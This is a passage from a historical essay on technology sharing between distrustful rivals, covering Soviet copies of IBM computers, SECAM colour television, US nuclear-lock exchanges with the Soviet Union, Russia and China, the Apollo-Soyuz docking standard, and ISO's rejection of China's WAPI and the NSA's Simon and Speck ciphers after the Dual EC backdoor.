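The engineers had neither proper IBM documentation nor a working IBM machine. They designed their own processors, using Soviet-bloc circuits, to execute the same instructions as IBM's. They also brought in many new graduates to adapt the System/360 software. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, a participant considers this step decisive. The first model, the ES-1020, passed international tests in 1971, about six years after IBM's first System/360 machines appeared. It performed some 20,000 operations a second, and the ES-1050 of 1973 performed 450,000.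 Przhijalkovskiy stresses that the internal logic was original. Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, call the family "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360. Both descriptions can be true, because engineers who copy an architecture still have to work out how their machine will carry out its instructions.

The case shows that rivals can end up with compatible technology without trust or agreement. IBM did not consent and the American government tried to prevent the copying, but Soviet engineers could check whether they had succeeded by seeing if a program ran. A state could likewise copy a rival's published safety standard, but the rival could not tell from the copy whether that state had run any tests.

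Copying also made the bloc dependent on IBM, which alone decided how the architecture would develop. The bloc had to follow it to the next generation, System/370. Using stolen technology was also risky. The Americans learned what the Soviet Union wanted from documents supplied by a source in the KGB's technology directorate, code-named Farewell, and Lind and Mastanduno note that the United States sometimes passed along sabotaged equipment and faulty designs. A state that copies technology from a maker it distrusts therefore has to inspect it, which is difficult if it doesn't fully understand the design.

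### How far the bans explain the Soviet lag

Time magazine reported that in the late 1970s the most advanced computers in general Soviet use were still close copies of machines IBM had introduced in 1964. CoCom's defenders could attribute some of that lag to the embargo. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. However, he was judging his own programme, and his figure does not separate the effect of the controls from other causes of the lead.

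The Pentagon later calculated from the Farewell documents that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The starting figure is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate, so it is best not to rely heavily on either. Still, the reduction suggests that access to Western technology mattered and that tighter controls might have kept the gap wider. But a ban alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union remained years behind even after acquiring a great deal of that technology.

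Lind and Mastanduno, who review these estimates, think the most important factor was perhaps the Soviet economy's inability to develop civilian technology and to absorb and spread what it obtained abroad. A weak CoCom suits their argument that today's American chip controls on China will disappoint, but the history of the Unified System supports them. No Western ban made Soviet institutes build incompatible machines before 1966. In September 1969, two years before the first copied computer passed its tests, Dorodnitsyn told officials that the country's stock of software matched the American stock of about 1960.

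Soviet planners then added to their own problems by giving military inspectors control over the development of every Soviet model. Przhijalkovskiy thinks the resulting weight, delay and expense outweighed the gains in reliability. The armed forces bought no more than a fifth of the machines, so civilian customers paid for standards they did not need. Military control reflected a kind of distrust, since a state that felt secure might have kept its soldiers out of civilian computing, but the Western bans did not require it. In *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, the CIA judged the project to be at least three years behind schedule. The bloc hoped to have 35,000 of the computers running by 1980, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). It seems to have built only about 15,000 over the life of the programme.

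The copying itself may also have caused some of the lag. The historian Chris Miller argues that the Soviets' strategy of acquiring and copying American chips "condemned them to backwardness" because the originals improved so quickly. The embargo made copying harder, but Soviet officials chose to copy, and many had good reasons for wanting IBM's software.

### Colour television

Colour television is a useful comparison because France wanted the Soviet Union to have its technology. In the early 1960s European governments could choose from three systems. The American system, NTSC, transmitted its colour signals together. The French system, SECAM, sent them alternately, and a memory in each set held one until the next arrived. PAL, from the West German company Telefunken, reversed part of the colour signal on alternate lines so that errors tended to cancel out. According to Time's *Europe*, a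 report from the period, the rival sets differed in only about 5 percent of their parts.

France and the Soviet Union signed a cooperation agreement on colour television in Paris on 22 March 1965 (United Nations, *No. 28418. France and Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 2000). Shortly afterwards, the ITU's radio committee met in Vienna to seek a single European standard. SECAM received 22 votes, mostly from Eastern European countries, against 12 for PAL and 6 for NTSC (Gaillard, *The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets' market in France (1948-1985)*, 2007), but the committee could only make recommendations. Neither this meeting nor a second one in Oslo in 1966 produced a single standard. France, the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe adopted SECAM, and most of Western Europe adopted PAL.

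French officials had strong commercial reasons for wanting a separate system. West German factories produced television sets for 25 to 30 percent less than French ones, and a ministerial adviser warned in 1965 that a common standard would expose French manufacturers to direct competition they could not yet survive. National pride also mattered. France's leading computer maker, Bull, had entered an alliance with the American company General Electric in 1964, and SECAM showed that French industry could still succeed alone.

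The same adviser explained that the Soviet deal was meant to make PAL collapse. He expected the socialist countries, including East Germany, to follow Moscow, and West Germany to follow East Germany. East Germany did choose SECAM in March 1969, but West Germany did not follow and PAL survived. Some accounts, repeated by the reference site EncycloReader, attribute the Eastern European choice to Cold War manoeuvring. SECAM would have been a weak barrier to West German programmes, because East German sets could still show them in black and white.

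Agreement on television standards did not follow alliances. France and West Germany signed a friendship treaty in January 1963, but the French information minister could not persuade his German counterpart to support SECAM, the French colour television system. France, although a member of CoCom, then reached an agreement with the Soviet Union. Paris and Moscow had hoped to show that countries from opposing military blocs could work together on an ambitious technical project, but according to *Franco-Soviet SECAM* (2021), a study of French diplomatic archives, the result showed the limits of their cooperation. Western Europe had already divided over black-and-white television by 1951. Britain used 405 lines, France 819 and most of its neighbours 625, while Belgium ended up with four variants.

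The separation benefited the French television industry at first. Imports supplied only 6 percent of the colour sets sold in France in 1970, and SECAM patents earned 500 million francs on research costing 100 million, partly because PAL used some of them. But French viewers paid more for their sets, which in 1967 cost about 80 percent more than in West Germany. The older 819-line system probably explains more of that difference than SECAM, which had barely begun broadcasting.

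SECAM also made recordings awkward to edit, so most stations often worked in PAL and converted the result for broadcast, according to RedShark News' *France had a national HD TV system in 1949*. In 1975 cheaper components let Philips' French subsidiary build sets that received both systems. This meant manufacturers did not have to wait for any government to change its standard, though Gaillard observes that viewers bore the cost.

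## 1961 to 2020: how rivals shared nuclear safety methods and a docking standard

While CoCom kept Western computers out of the Soviet Union, the American government was telling Moscow how it locked its own nuclear weapons, hoping Soviet engineers would copy the idea. The lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), is a switch inside a weapon that blocks the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. A thief or mutinous officer without the code cannot set the weapon off. Early American PALs were electromechanical combination locks. Designers later put the switch deep inside the warhead, where it is hard to reach without wrecking the weapon, and made it disable the warhead after a few wrong codes.

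A state has reason to want its enemy to have such a lock, because it could be the target if an officer fired a missile without orders. A PAL does not stop a launch that the leadership has ordered, so fitting one does not weaken the enemy's deterrent. The sender takes some risk, since a government with good locks may feel able to disperse its weapons more widely and keep them readier to fire. But the sender gains from the enemy's lock even if the enemy does nothing in return, so the trust threshold is close to zero.

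### Four American decisions

Despite this, the United States has sometimes shared its nuclear safety methods and sometimes refused. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tried to explain why in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He used archives and interviews to compare four such decisions.

| Recipient | Period | Type of method | American decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
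| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Earlier explanations focused on the political harm to the state sharing safety methods and the danger that its help would also let the recipient build better weapons. Ding argues that the complexity of the technology also matters.

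In the Soviet case, sharing the concept of permissive action links (PALs) was enough. An engineer who knows that a weapon can carry a coded lock, and roughly what the lock does, can design one for a warhead that no American has seen. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described PALs in a speech at a symposium in Michigan, and the Kennedy administration wanted Soviet officials to hear about it. The two countries had come close to war over Cuba only two months earlier, so sharing at this level evidently required little trust.

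The methods Russia received were harder to share, but its weapons scientists already knew their American counterparts. Some had met during the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each side measured a nuclear test at the other's site. The two countries' weapons laboratories began working together directly in 1992. In December 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which let their scientists share unclassified technical information on protecting warheads from accidents and theft.

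China and Pakistan had no comparable relationship with the American laboratories. The New York Times reported in 2007 that some officials feared Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from PALs, and that the Clinton administration had withheld them from China for the same reason. The Bush administration instead spent almost $100 million on other help for Pakistan, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

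### Know-how and backdoors

Ding's explanation depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that documents do not capture and people pass on by working together. Complex safety methods require a lot of it, and they are difficult to discuss without also discussing the weapon. One example is "one-point safety", which means a warhead will not produce a significant nuclear yield if its explosive goes off by accident at any single point. Meeting this requirement depends on how designers arrange the explosive around the nuclear core, which states guard closely. An engineer who helps a foreign colleague meet it may reveal something about the weapons at home, and the colleague's questions may be just as revealing. Ding argues that scientists need robust technical cooperation first, because it builds the trust that lets them pass on know-how without giving away secrets.

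The recipient worries instead that the device might contain a backdoor. According to the New York Times report, Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads could include a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the weapons off. The suspicion was reasonable because the United States had passed sabotaged equipment to Soviet buyers in the 1980s.

It is hard to ease both the American fear of revealing too much and the recipient's fear of a backdoor. If the United States hands over a finished, sealed lock, it reveals very little, but the recipient cannot be sure what is inside. Teaching the recipient to build the lock reduces the fear of a backdoor but requires American engineers to explain much more. A close working relationship makes that teaching easier. It does less to make a sealed lock trustworthy, since even a friendly engineer might work for an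 agency that wants a backdoor.

### Other explanations for the same cases

Four cases are a small sample, and only one involves a simple method. The Soviet case does not show whether Washington would have shared a simple method with Pakistan.

Russia also differed from China and Pakistan in ways that the older explanations emphasise. The collapse of the Soviet Union had left weapons and nuclear material poorly guarded, which gave Americans an urgent reason to help. Russia also had less to learn than China, since the Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 for the United States and about 45 for China. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that Americans dealt with the Russians as peers, while China clearly had more to gain. Hecker directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997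 and helped lead the exchanges with both countries.

Supplying Pakistan with locks for its nuclear weapons also raises a legal problem. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from helping any other state make nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is not one of the five. Lawyers could argue about whether providing a lock counts as help.

Trust is the hardest part of the theory to test. If the only sign that American and Russian scientists trusted each other is that they worked closely together, then trust adds nothing to the explanation. Interviews help a little, but scientists looking back on a successful exchange will probably remember a good deal of trust. They also cannot speak for their governments, which had to approve whatever they shared. The Chinese case is useful because the scientists seem to have got on well before Washington decided what they could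 discuss.

### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

Chinese physicists visited Los Alamos in 1978, shortly before China and the United States established diplomatic relations. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, became the first person from the West to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels and brought home rock samples and a Chinese request for help with permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it.

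That reason looks weak. The treaty's ban on assistance applies to states without nuclear weapons, and the treaty counts China as a nuclear power because it tested a device in 1964, before the 1967 cutoff. The officials may have had other objections, but Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The Chinese specialists asked for PALs by name, so they already knew the concept and wanted the engineering.

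Cooperation on civilian nuclear material was easier. After China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, American laboratories taught Chinese specialists how to measure and track nuclear material so that nobody could remove any unnoticed. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long visits to learn these methods. According to Hecker, they formed the foundation of China's safeguards system.

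The weapons scientists also kept meeting, and both governments learned from the visits. Five Americans toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites in 1990. Three had links to American intelligence analysis, and their Chinese hosts knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists. When a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return, the Department of Energy refused.

In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, in Sichuan province, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They found their hosts candid and keen on joint research. That same week, without the visitors' knowledge, the academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur as a step towards a more advanced warhead. Hecker's confidence in the Chinese scientists may have been justified within limits, but they evidently would not tell him what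 mattered most.

By then Los Alamos had concluded that China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful handling. The designs did not appear to be one-point safe, and they apparently did not yet use insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. The Chinese scientists said they were particularly interested in working on the safety of weapon designs. Hecker recommended including this work in a joint programme that would begin with basic science, "always the best place to start to build trust".

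The State Department instead confined the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about espionage and possible Chinese links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The programme also expanded to other laboratories, and Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with the weapons scientists.

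This history fits Ding's result better than it fits the proposed mechanism. China did not get complex safety methods, and the laboratories did lack a robust working relationship, but partly because Washington kept one from growing. Distrust between the governments therefore came first and partly caused the technical obstacle that Ding describes. Ding could fairly answer that a few visits are not robust cooperation, and that even with a willing government, the scientists would have needed to work together for years before they could discuss warhead design.

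### The Cox Report and after

Under the narrower programme, workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Hecker hoped that success in the permitted areas would make cooperation on warhead safety possible.

Then a committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The committee completed its classified report in January 1999, and a New York Times article that March named Los Alamos as the source of the breach. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, say the committee alleged that Beijing was using the laboratory programme itself as an intelligence tool. American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, but the Chinese side formally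 suspended it.

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons development. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Nobody has proved that the leak came from Los Alamos. The panel also urged the government to weigh how laboratory contacts might help safety and nonproliferation. Hecker says Congress and the administration ignored this advice.

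Hecker believes that Chinese scientists were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in the details of particular weapons. Knowing how to organise research can stay useful long after a specific design is out of date. Hecker means this as a defence of the exchanges, but a critic could use it against them. China later rebuilt its weapons academy as a modern scientific laboratory, apparently on the American model, with help from scientists who had trained in the United States. If safety methods depend on tacit knowledge, weapons programmes can benefit from such knowledge too, and a government cannot easily share only the part that serves safety.

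China improved its weapons despite the refusal to share. By 1994, Los Alamos suspected that Russia might have helped China with PALs. China demonstrated insensitive explosives on its own in its last nuclear test, in July 1996, and the same series of tests gave it smaller and lighter warheads. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes have worked together since the early 1990s, mostly on weapons science rather than safety.

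In 2004 Hecker tried to restart the exchanges. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter from the Department of Energy stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the department's weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because of what the Cox Report had implied. Brooks thought the Chinese should look to the future. The matter was partly personal for Qian, because many people in China had believed the report and concluded that the country's celebrated weapons scientists were copyists. The letter would have revealed no secrets, but it would have embarrassed American politicians who had condemned the programme, so it would have been a fairly costly signal in Kydd's sense.

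Without the letter, the laboratories could work only with China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they helped improve security at 11 facilities that held large amounts of radioactive material. A Chinese training centre for nuclear security opened in 2016 under an agreement with the Obama administration. Hecker thinks some of these methods reached the weapons sites through China's own civilian scientists, though Americans can no longer check.

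### Unofficial dialogue

Stanford University revived contact with the weapons academy outside government channels. Between June 2014 and October 2019 it held six workshops in Beijing, mainly on nuclear and radiological terrorism and later on North Korea. Brandt and Hecker explain that the organisers compared threats and largely avoided equipment design, partly to protect intellectual property and partly because China could already build what it needed. At a 2016 workshop, young specialists from both countries worked out how terrorists might obtain radioactive material and spread it in an imaginary city. In 2017 participants tested different arrangements of radiation detectors against several of those plots.

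The organisers also encouraged the two sides to build shared risk models. Chinese and American analysts could agree on how the parts of a problem fitted together but enter different estimates of, say, a terrorist group's capability, and they would then know where they disagreed. This cooperation is modest, but it avoids most of Ding's difficulty because nobody has to describe a weapon.

The pandemic halted the workshops in early 2020. Brandt and Hecker concede that the success of such programmes is hard to measure, and they judge it largely by attendance and the enthusiasm of Chinese colleagues. Hecker cites a 2020 review of several unofficial nuclear dialogues by Brad Roberts, who found that they had improved each side's understanding of the other's terms and doctrines without significantly reducing mistrust between the two countries.

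The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has continued some contact through an unofficial dialogue on nuclear security with two Chinese organisations, holding several meetings since 2018, even while official channels were down. In Beijing, NTI has also promoted "fail-safe reviews", in which a nuclear-armed state commissions an independent check of the safety and security of its own weapons without having to show a rival anything. By July 2026, Hecker judged official military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters to be "essentially nonexistent".

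### The Apollo-Soyuz docking system

Spacecraft docking technology was much easier for the Cold War rivals to share. On 17 July 1975 an Apollo craft carrying three Americans docked in orbit with a Soyuz carrying two Soviet cosmonauts, in what NASA calls the first international human spaceflight. The mission tested whether the two countries' docking systems could work together, partly so that one country might someday rescue the other's crew.

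Earlier docking systems generally had a probe on one craft and a socket on the other. The engineers replaced these with an "androgynous" design, in which both craft carried a ring with guides and latches. Either craft could take the active role by extending its ring to catch the other, which stayed passive. Neither country had to accept a permanently passive role, and a rescue craft would not need a docking mechanism opposite to that of the craft it was rescuing. During the mission, Apollo and Soyuz separated and docked again with their roles reversed.

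Before NASA's engineers first flew to Moscow in October 1970, American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers warned them that the Soviets would talk at length and then refuse to cooperate, according to *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project (copy hosted by Apollo Explorer).

The shared docking design grew out of an American idea. On the 1970 trip, Caldwell Johnson, the lead American designer, described a system built around a ring and cone, and Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the Soviet designer, began working on a variation of it. When the teams compared versions in Moscow in November 1971, the Americans proposed four guides and hydraulic shock absorbers, while Syromyatnikov proposed three guides and electromechanical absorbers. The Americans wanted plenty of absorbers because a hydraulic one was most likely to fail by leaking, whereas it was better to have few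 of the Soviet kind because they were most likely to jam.

The American and Soviet teams quickly agreed to start from the Soviet docking design, because the Soviets had already invested a good deal in theirs and the Americans had invested little. Each team could build its own shock absorbers as long as they could take the force of docking. The capture latches followed the American design, and the latches that locked the ships together followed the Soviet one. The teams mostly had to choose a compatibility standard, and neither side stood to gain by secretly building a ring that didn't fit.

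The arrangement also limited what each country had to reveal, since most of the standard concerned the parts that touched. But engineers also had to deal with the ships' different cabin atmospheres. Apollo used pure oxygen, while Soyuz used an air mixture at a higher pressure. According to RussianSpaceWeb, engineers judged a common life-support system impossible, so they put an airlock between the ships.

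The engineers could test compatibility themselves, and planned to start with a two-fifths-scale model, but they still depended on personal contact. Johnson reported that many understandings were reached outside the formal meetings, and that designers needed to talk often in person, with the authority to make decisions on the spot. Apollo Explorer recounts that later, after both sides had agreed to freeze the shared parts, NASA found that some pins and sockets might bind and cause a cable to fail, so it decided to change them and telexed the Soviet project director. Even with a good written standard, the engineers needed a working relationship, but theirs was much easier to build than one between weapons designers.

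Hackaday's *The Apollo Soyuz Legacy Lives On Fifty Years Later* (2025) credits the mission with leading directly to the American Space Shuttle's flights to the Russian station Mir in the 1990s, and then to the International Space Station, where descendants of the docking system are still in use. The docking design did survive, but "directly" is too strong, because cooperation lapsed in between. Relations deteriorated after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and the Shuttle did not dock with Mir until after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

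### The Wolf Amendment and China's space station

The United States has taken almost the opposite approach to China in space. In 2011 Congress adopted the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or any Chinese-owned company, or on hosting Chinese visitors at NASA facilities. There is a procedure for exceptions, but Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* says the law has in practice completely stalled talks on cooperation between the two space agencies. That is slightly overstated, since NASA confirmed in 2021 that it had exchanged orbital data with China to reduce the risk of a collision between their spacecraft at Mars. Such data is about the simplest kind of safety information to share.

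Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies defends the amendment, arguing that China's space programme is entangled with its military and that Beijing values transparency less than the Soviet Union did. If he is right, Apollo-Soyuz is a poor guide to cooperation with China. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council replies that existing export rules already protect sensitive technology, and that the amendment prevents small, gradual projects because each would require a major change of policy. For safety standards, Hart's argument is stronger. Export rules can treat a docking ring differently from a missile part, but a ban on nearly all bilateral work stops engineers from learning which subjects they could safely share and from forming the relationships that Ding considers necessary for sharing harder subjects.

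A rule that the Trump administration proposed in 2026 would in effect extend the amendment's restrictions to all federally funded research, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. A temporary funding law delayed the rule from October to December. The Post analysed 50,000 of the nearly half a million public comments and found that about 88 percent of those it analysed were negative.

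China has its own space station, Tiangong, which CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) describes as a rival to the ageing, American-led International Space Station. China had planned a station since 1992, so the Wolf Amendment was not the original cause, but it removed one of the few ways the two programmes might have grown closer. Muhammad Zeeshan Ali of Pakistan became the first foreigner to visit Tiangong on 25 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's Shenzhou-24 spaceship docks with Tiangong space station* (2026).

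## 2003 to 2018: two government-backed encryption standards that ISO turned down

American and Soviet engineers could check a docking ring by joining it to its counterpart. Connecting two devices that use the same encryption standard shows that they work together, but not whether the designer of the cipher, the scrambling method inside the standard, can also read the messages. China asked the standards body ISO to adopt an encryption standard in 2004, and the United States proposed two ciphers in 2014. ISO turned both proposals down, and both times delegates complained that the proposer was withholding information.

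### China's wireless mandate

China had a real security reason to want a new wireless standard. Early Wi-Fi equipment relied on WEP, an easily broken scheme in which everyone on a network shared one 40-bit key. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the US-based professional body that writes the Wi-Fi specifications, was behind schedule on a replacement called 802.11i. In 2001 the Chinese government formed a group that included Huawei and Lenovo to write a Chinese solution. It published the result, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), as a national standard in May 2003.

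The government then made WAPI compulsory. Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, describes a decree of 26 November 2003 that banned the manufacture, import and sale of wireless network equipment without WAPI from 1 December. The cipher was a state secret. Eleven Chinese companies had permission to use it, and a foreign manufacturer had to reach an agreement with one of them. Many of the eleven competed with the foreign firms, and none was obliged to license the technology to them.

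After foreign companies protested, the government moved the deadline to 1 June 2004. Broadcom, the largest maker of Wi-Fi chips, said it might stay out of the Chinese market rather than risk exposing its designs. Intel announced in April that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips, and a Chinese ministry official confirmed that the royalties demanded were more than Intel would accept.

In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative sent a joint letter to two Chinese vice premiers. Rollins (2004) quotes a passage from it in *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi*, a presentation for an American industry group. The three officials wrote that no other country forced a particular encryption standard on ordinary consumers. They were particularly concerned that foreign suppliers would have to form joint ventures and hand over technology. They do not mention backdoors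 in the quoted passage.

China was in a weak position to insist. Only one company, Founder, had certified WAPI products, and two ministry officials told Gao that its access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi and were too expensive to make. On 21 April Vice Premier Wu Yi agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI in light of comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international standards bodies. In return, the United States promised to ease some controls on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for "market economy" status at the World Trade Organization. The two governments could accept this trade bargain without thinking better of each other.

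### The ISO vote of 2006

When China took WAPI to ISO, three of its five representatives could not get American visas for the first meeting, in Orlando in November 2004. The organisers of the next meeting, in Frankfurt, took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out. ISO later agreed to consider WAPI alongside 802.11i, and both went to a fast-track ballot in October 2005.

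IEEE campaigned hard for its own proposal. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Proposed general comments for NB's on ISO/IEC JTC1 Fast Track ballot* (2006) gave national bodies ready-made objections to submit with a vote against WAPI. Several were practical: WAPI deleted WEP from the standard, which would have left more than 200 million existing devices out of compliance, and companies outside China had tried for two years to buy a WAPI device without success.

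The working group's strongest point was that outsiders could not judge the security of a standard whose cipher, SMS4, they had never seen. The group suggested that China could publish SMS4, make it mandatory and allow time for independent review, or do the same with a different cipher.

In the ballot that closed on 7 March 2006, WAPI received 8 votes in favour and 17 against, while 802.11i received 24 in favour and 3 against, according to an ISO statement reported by IT World Canada. InformationWeek reported at the time that some members explained that WAPI's development had been relatively closed and that China had not disclosed its security algorithms. Gao adds that members could not be sure WAPI had no backdoor.

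The timing complicates that explanation, because China had declassified SMS4 in January 2006, according to the developers' site Linux Wireless. But two months is very little time to study a new cipher, so the disclosure that China's critics wanted came too late to change many minds. In June, Wagner (2006) pointed out in *Chinese WAPI protocol*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that SMS4 had still received little if any expert scrutiny, and far less than AES, the cipher in 802.11i.

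China's standards group accused IEEE of "dirty tricks" and of misleading the voters, and said it had 49 pieces of evidence, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. China filed two appeals. In June its delegation walked out of the follow-up meeting in Prague, as Hawke (2006) reported in *China Walks Out of Encryption Meeting*. IEEE denied any impropriety and repeated its offer to combine parts of WAPI with its own standard.

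The complaint had some basis. Other ISO members also mentioned intense lobbying, and IEEE had written both the rival proposal and the model objections. But IEEE's competing interest did not make the objections wrong, and for most of the process nobody outside a small Chinese group could have examined the cipher.

### Dual EC and the Snowden documents

In November 2005, while its members were voting on WAPI, ISO approved Dual EC, an American standard that probably did have a backdoor. It came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also protects the US government's communications. Dual EC generates the random-looking numbers that computers use to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict its output can work out the keys.

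The generator keeps a secret internal number, s, and uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. On such a curve it is easy to multiply a point by a number but impractical to work backwards and find the number. At each step the generator releases most of the digits of sQ and uses sP to form its next internal number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees an output, guesses the few missing digits to recover sQ, and multiplies by d:

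d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the next internal number, and with it all the later output. Anyone who does not know d sees nothing unusual.

In 2007, mathematicians in private industry pointed out that Dual EC could hide a backdoor. They were able to do this because its specification was public, while the specification for SMS4 was not public at the time of the mandate. But a public specification had not stopped ISO from adopting Dual EC, because the danger lay in how P and Q were chosen, which the NSA never disclosed.

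Documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 made an innocent explanation much harder to believe. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017), a Reuters investigation, reports that the agency sought money in budget papers to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Other documents showed that the agency had guided Dual EC through four ISO meetings and counted its approval as a success. Reuters also found that the US government had paid the security company RSA $10 million to include Dual EC in a widely used software kit. ISO withdrew its endorsement of Dual EC. Nobody outside the agency can prove that it kept d, but few cryptographers now assume that it did not.

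### Simon and Speck at ISO

The NSA published two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, in June 2013, the same month as the first news reports based on Snowden's documents. Both encrypt data in fixed-size blocks by repeating a simple step, called a round, many times. They are meant for sensors and other cheap devices with little power or memory.

The agency wanted companies that sell to the US government to use the ciphers and thought ISO approval would encourage them. Ashur and Luykx explain in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that approval also brings an advantage under trade law, because a country will find it harder to block products containing a cipher it dislikes once that cipher is an international standard. Both cryptographers took part in the ISO discussions, which lasted three and a half years.

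Countries' positions did not follow their alliances. When ISO first asked for views, Russia and the United States supported standardisation, while Germany and Norway objected. Japan and Israel later joined the firmest opponents.

ISO appointed two of the ciphers' NSA designers as the project's editors, so they had to answer comments on their own work. Many comments asked for a design rationale, a document in which designers explain their choices and describe the attacks they have tried. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, one of the editors replied that it was not the designers' job to provide a rationale. Witnesses told Menn that NSA officials also questioned the critics' expertise.

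Dual EC came up in the same meeting. Debby Wallner, an NSA official who had also worked on its standardisation, called it the elephant in the room and said that the agency had apologised and it was time to move on. The official summary of the meeting omits this exchange, which is known only from the recollections of people who were there. Christian Wenzel-Benner, a German delegate, emailed dozens of cryptographers to ask how companies and citizens could rely on ciphers from a source that had compromised ISO standards only a few years earlier.

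The proposal went to three national ballots.

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ended February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Ended February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast. It failed the first ballot by one vote, with 26 countries abstaining, and passed the second by one vote. Many national bodies have no cryptographers to send, and Ashur and Luykx complain that these bodies tended to approve the proposal by default unless somebody approached them individually. They think the burden of proof for a security standard should fall on its supporters.

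The NSA made concessions between ballots. By 2017 it had dropped every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits. Small blocks are risky because encrypted blocks start to repeat sooner, and repeats can leak information about the message. With 64-bit blocks, a repeat becomes likely after about 2³² blocks, or 34 gigabytes of data. But the small versions were also the most efficient, and efficiency was the main reason for wanting new ciphers.

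### The argument over rounds

The agency finally released a 22-page design paper in 2017. Critics found that it relied mostly on attacks published by others, and they became especially suspicious of how the designers had chosen the number of rounds.

A cipher's security margin is the share of its rounds that the best known attack does not reach. The designers wrote that the margin for every version of Simon and Speck was over 25 percent. Delegates tried to reproduce this from the figures in the designers' paper. The version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and 128-bit keys has 68 rounds. According to the paper, a basic statistical pattern survives for 37 of them, and combining many patterns might extend that by 50 percent in the worst case. An attacker can usually add another round at each end. This brings the total to 57.5 rounds, which leaves a margin of about 15 percent.

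When delegates raised this, the designers changed the 50 percent to 25 percent and explained that the original figure had been a very cautious upper limit. The new figure gives a margin of about 29 percent. It may well have been right, but the designers based it partly on internal analysis that they did not publish, and it restored the margin they had promised. Designers whom the delegates trusted could have made the same correction with little objection.

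At the Berlin meeting in October 2017, delegates asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer either question. Although the second ballot had reached two-thirds approval, the working group decided that serious opposition remained and sent the proposal out for a third ballot.

The group cancelled the project in Wuhan, China, in April 2018. Of the 16 countries present, 8 voted to cancel, 4 wanted another ballot and 4 abstained. In its statement, the group noted that the designers had refused requests for more information about the design. It added that the decision was not a judgement on the quality of the ciphers, but that confidence in them had not reached the level a standard requires.

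Ashur was not a neutral observer. He represented Belgium in Wuhan, had co-written research on attacking Speck, and called the NSA's conduct "outrageously adversarial", as Computer Business Review reported. But Menn, who interviewed a dozen current and former delegates and saw some of their emails, gives much the same account of the dispute up to the second ballot.

### The NSA's defence

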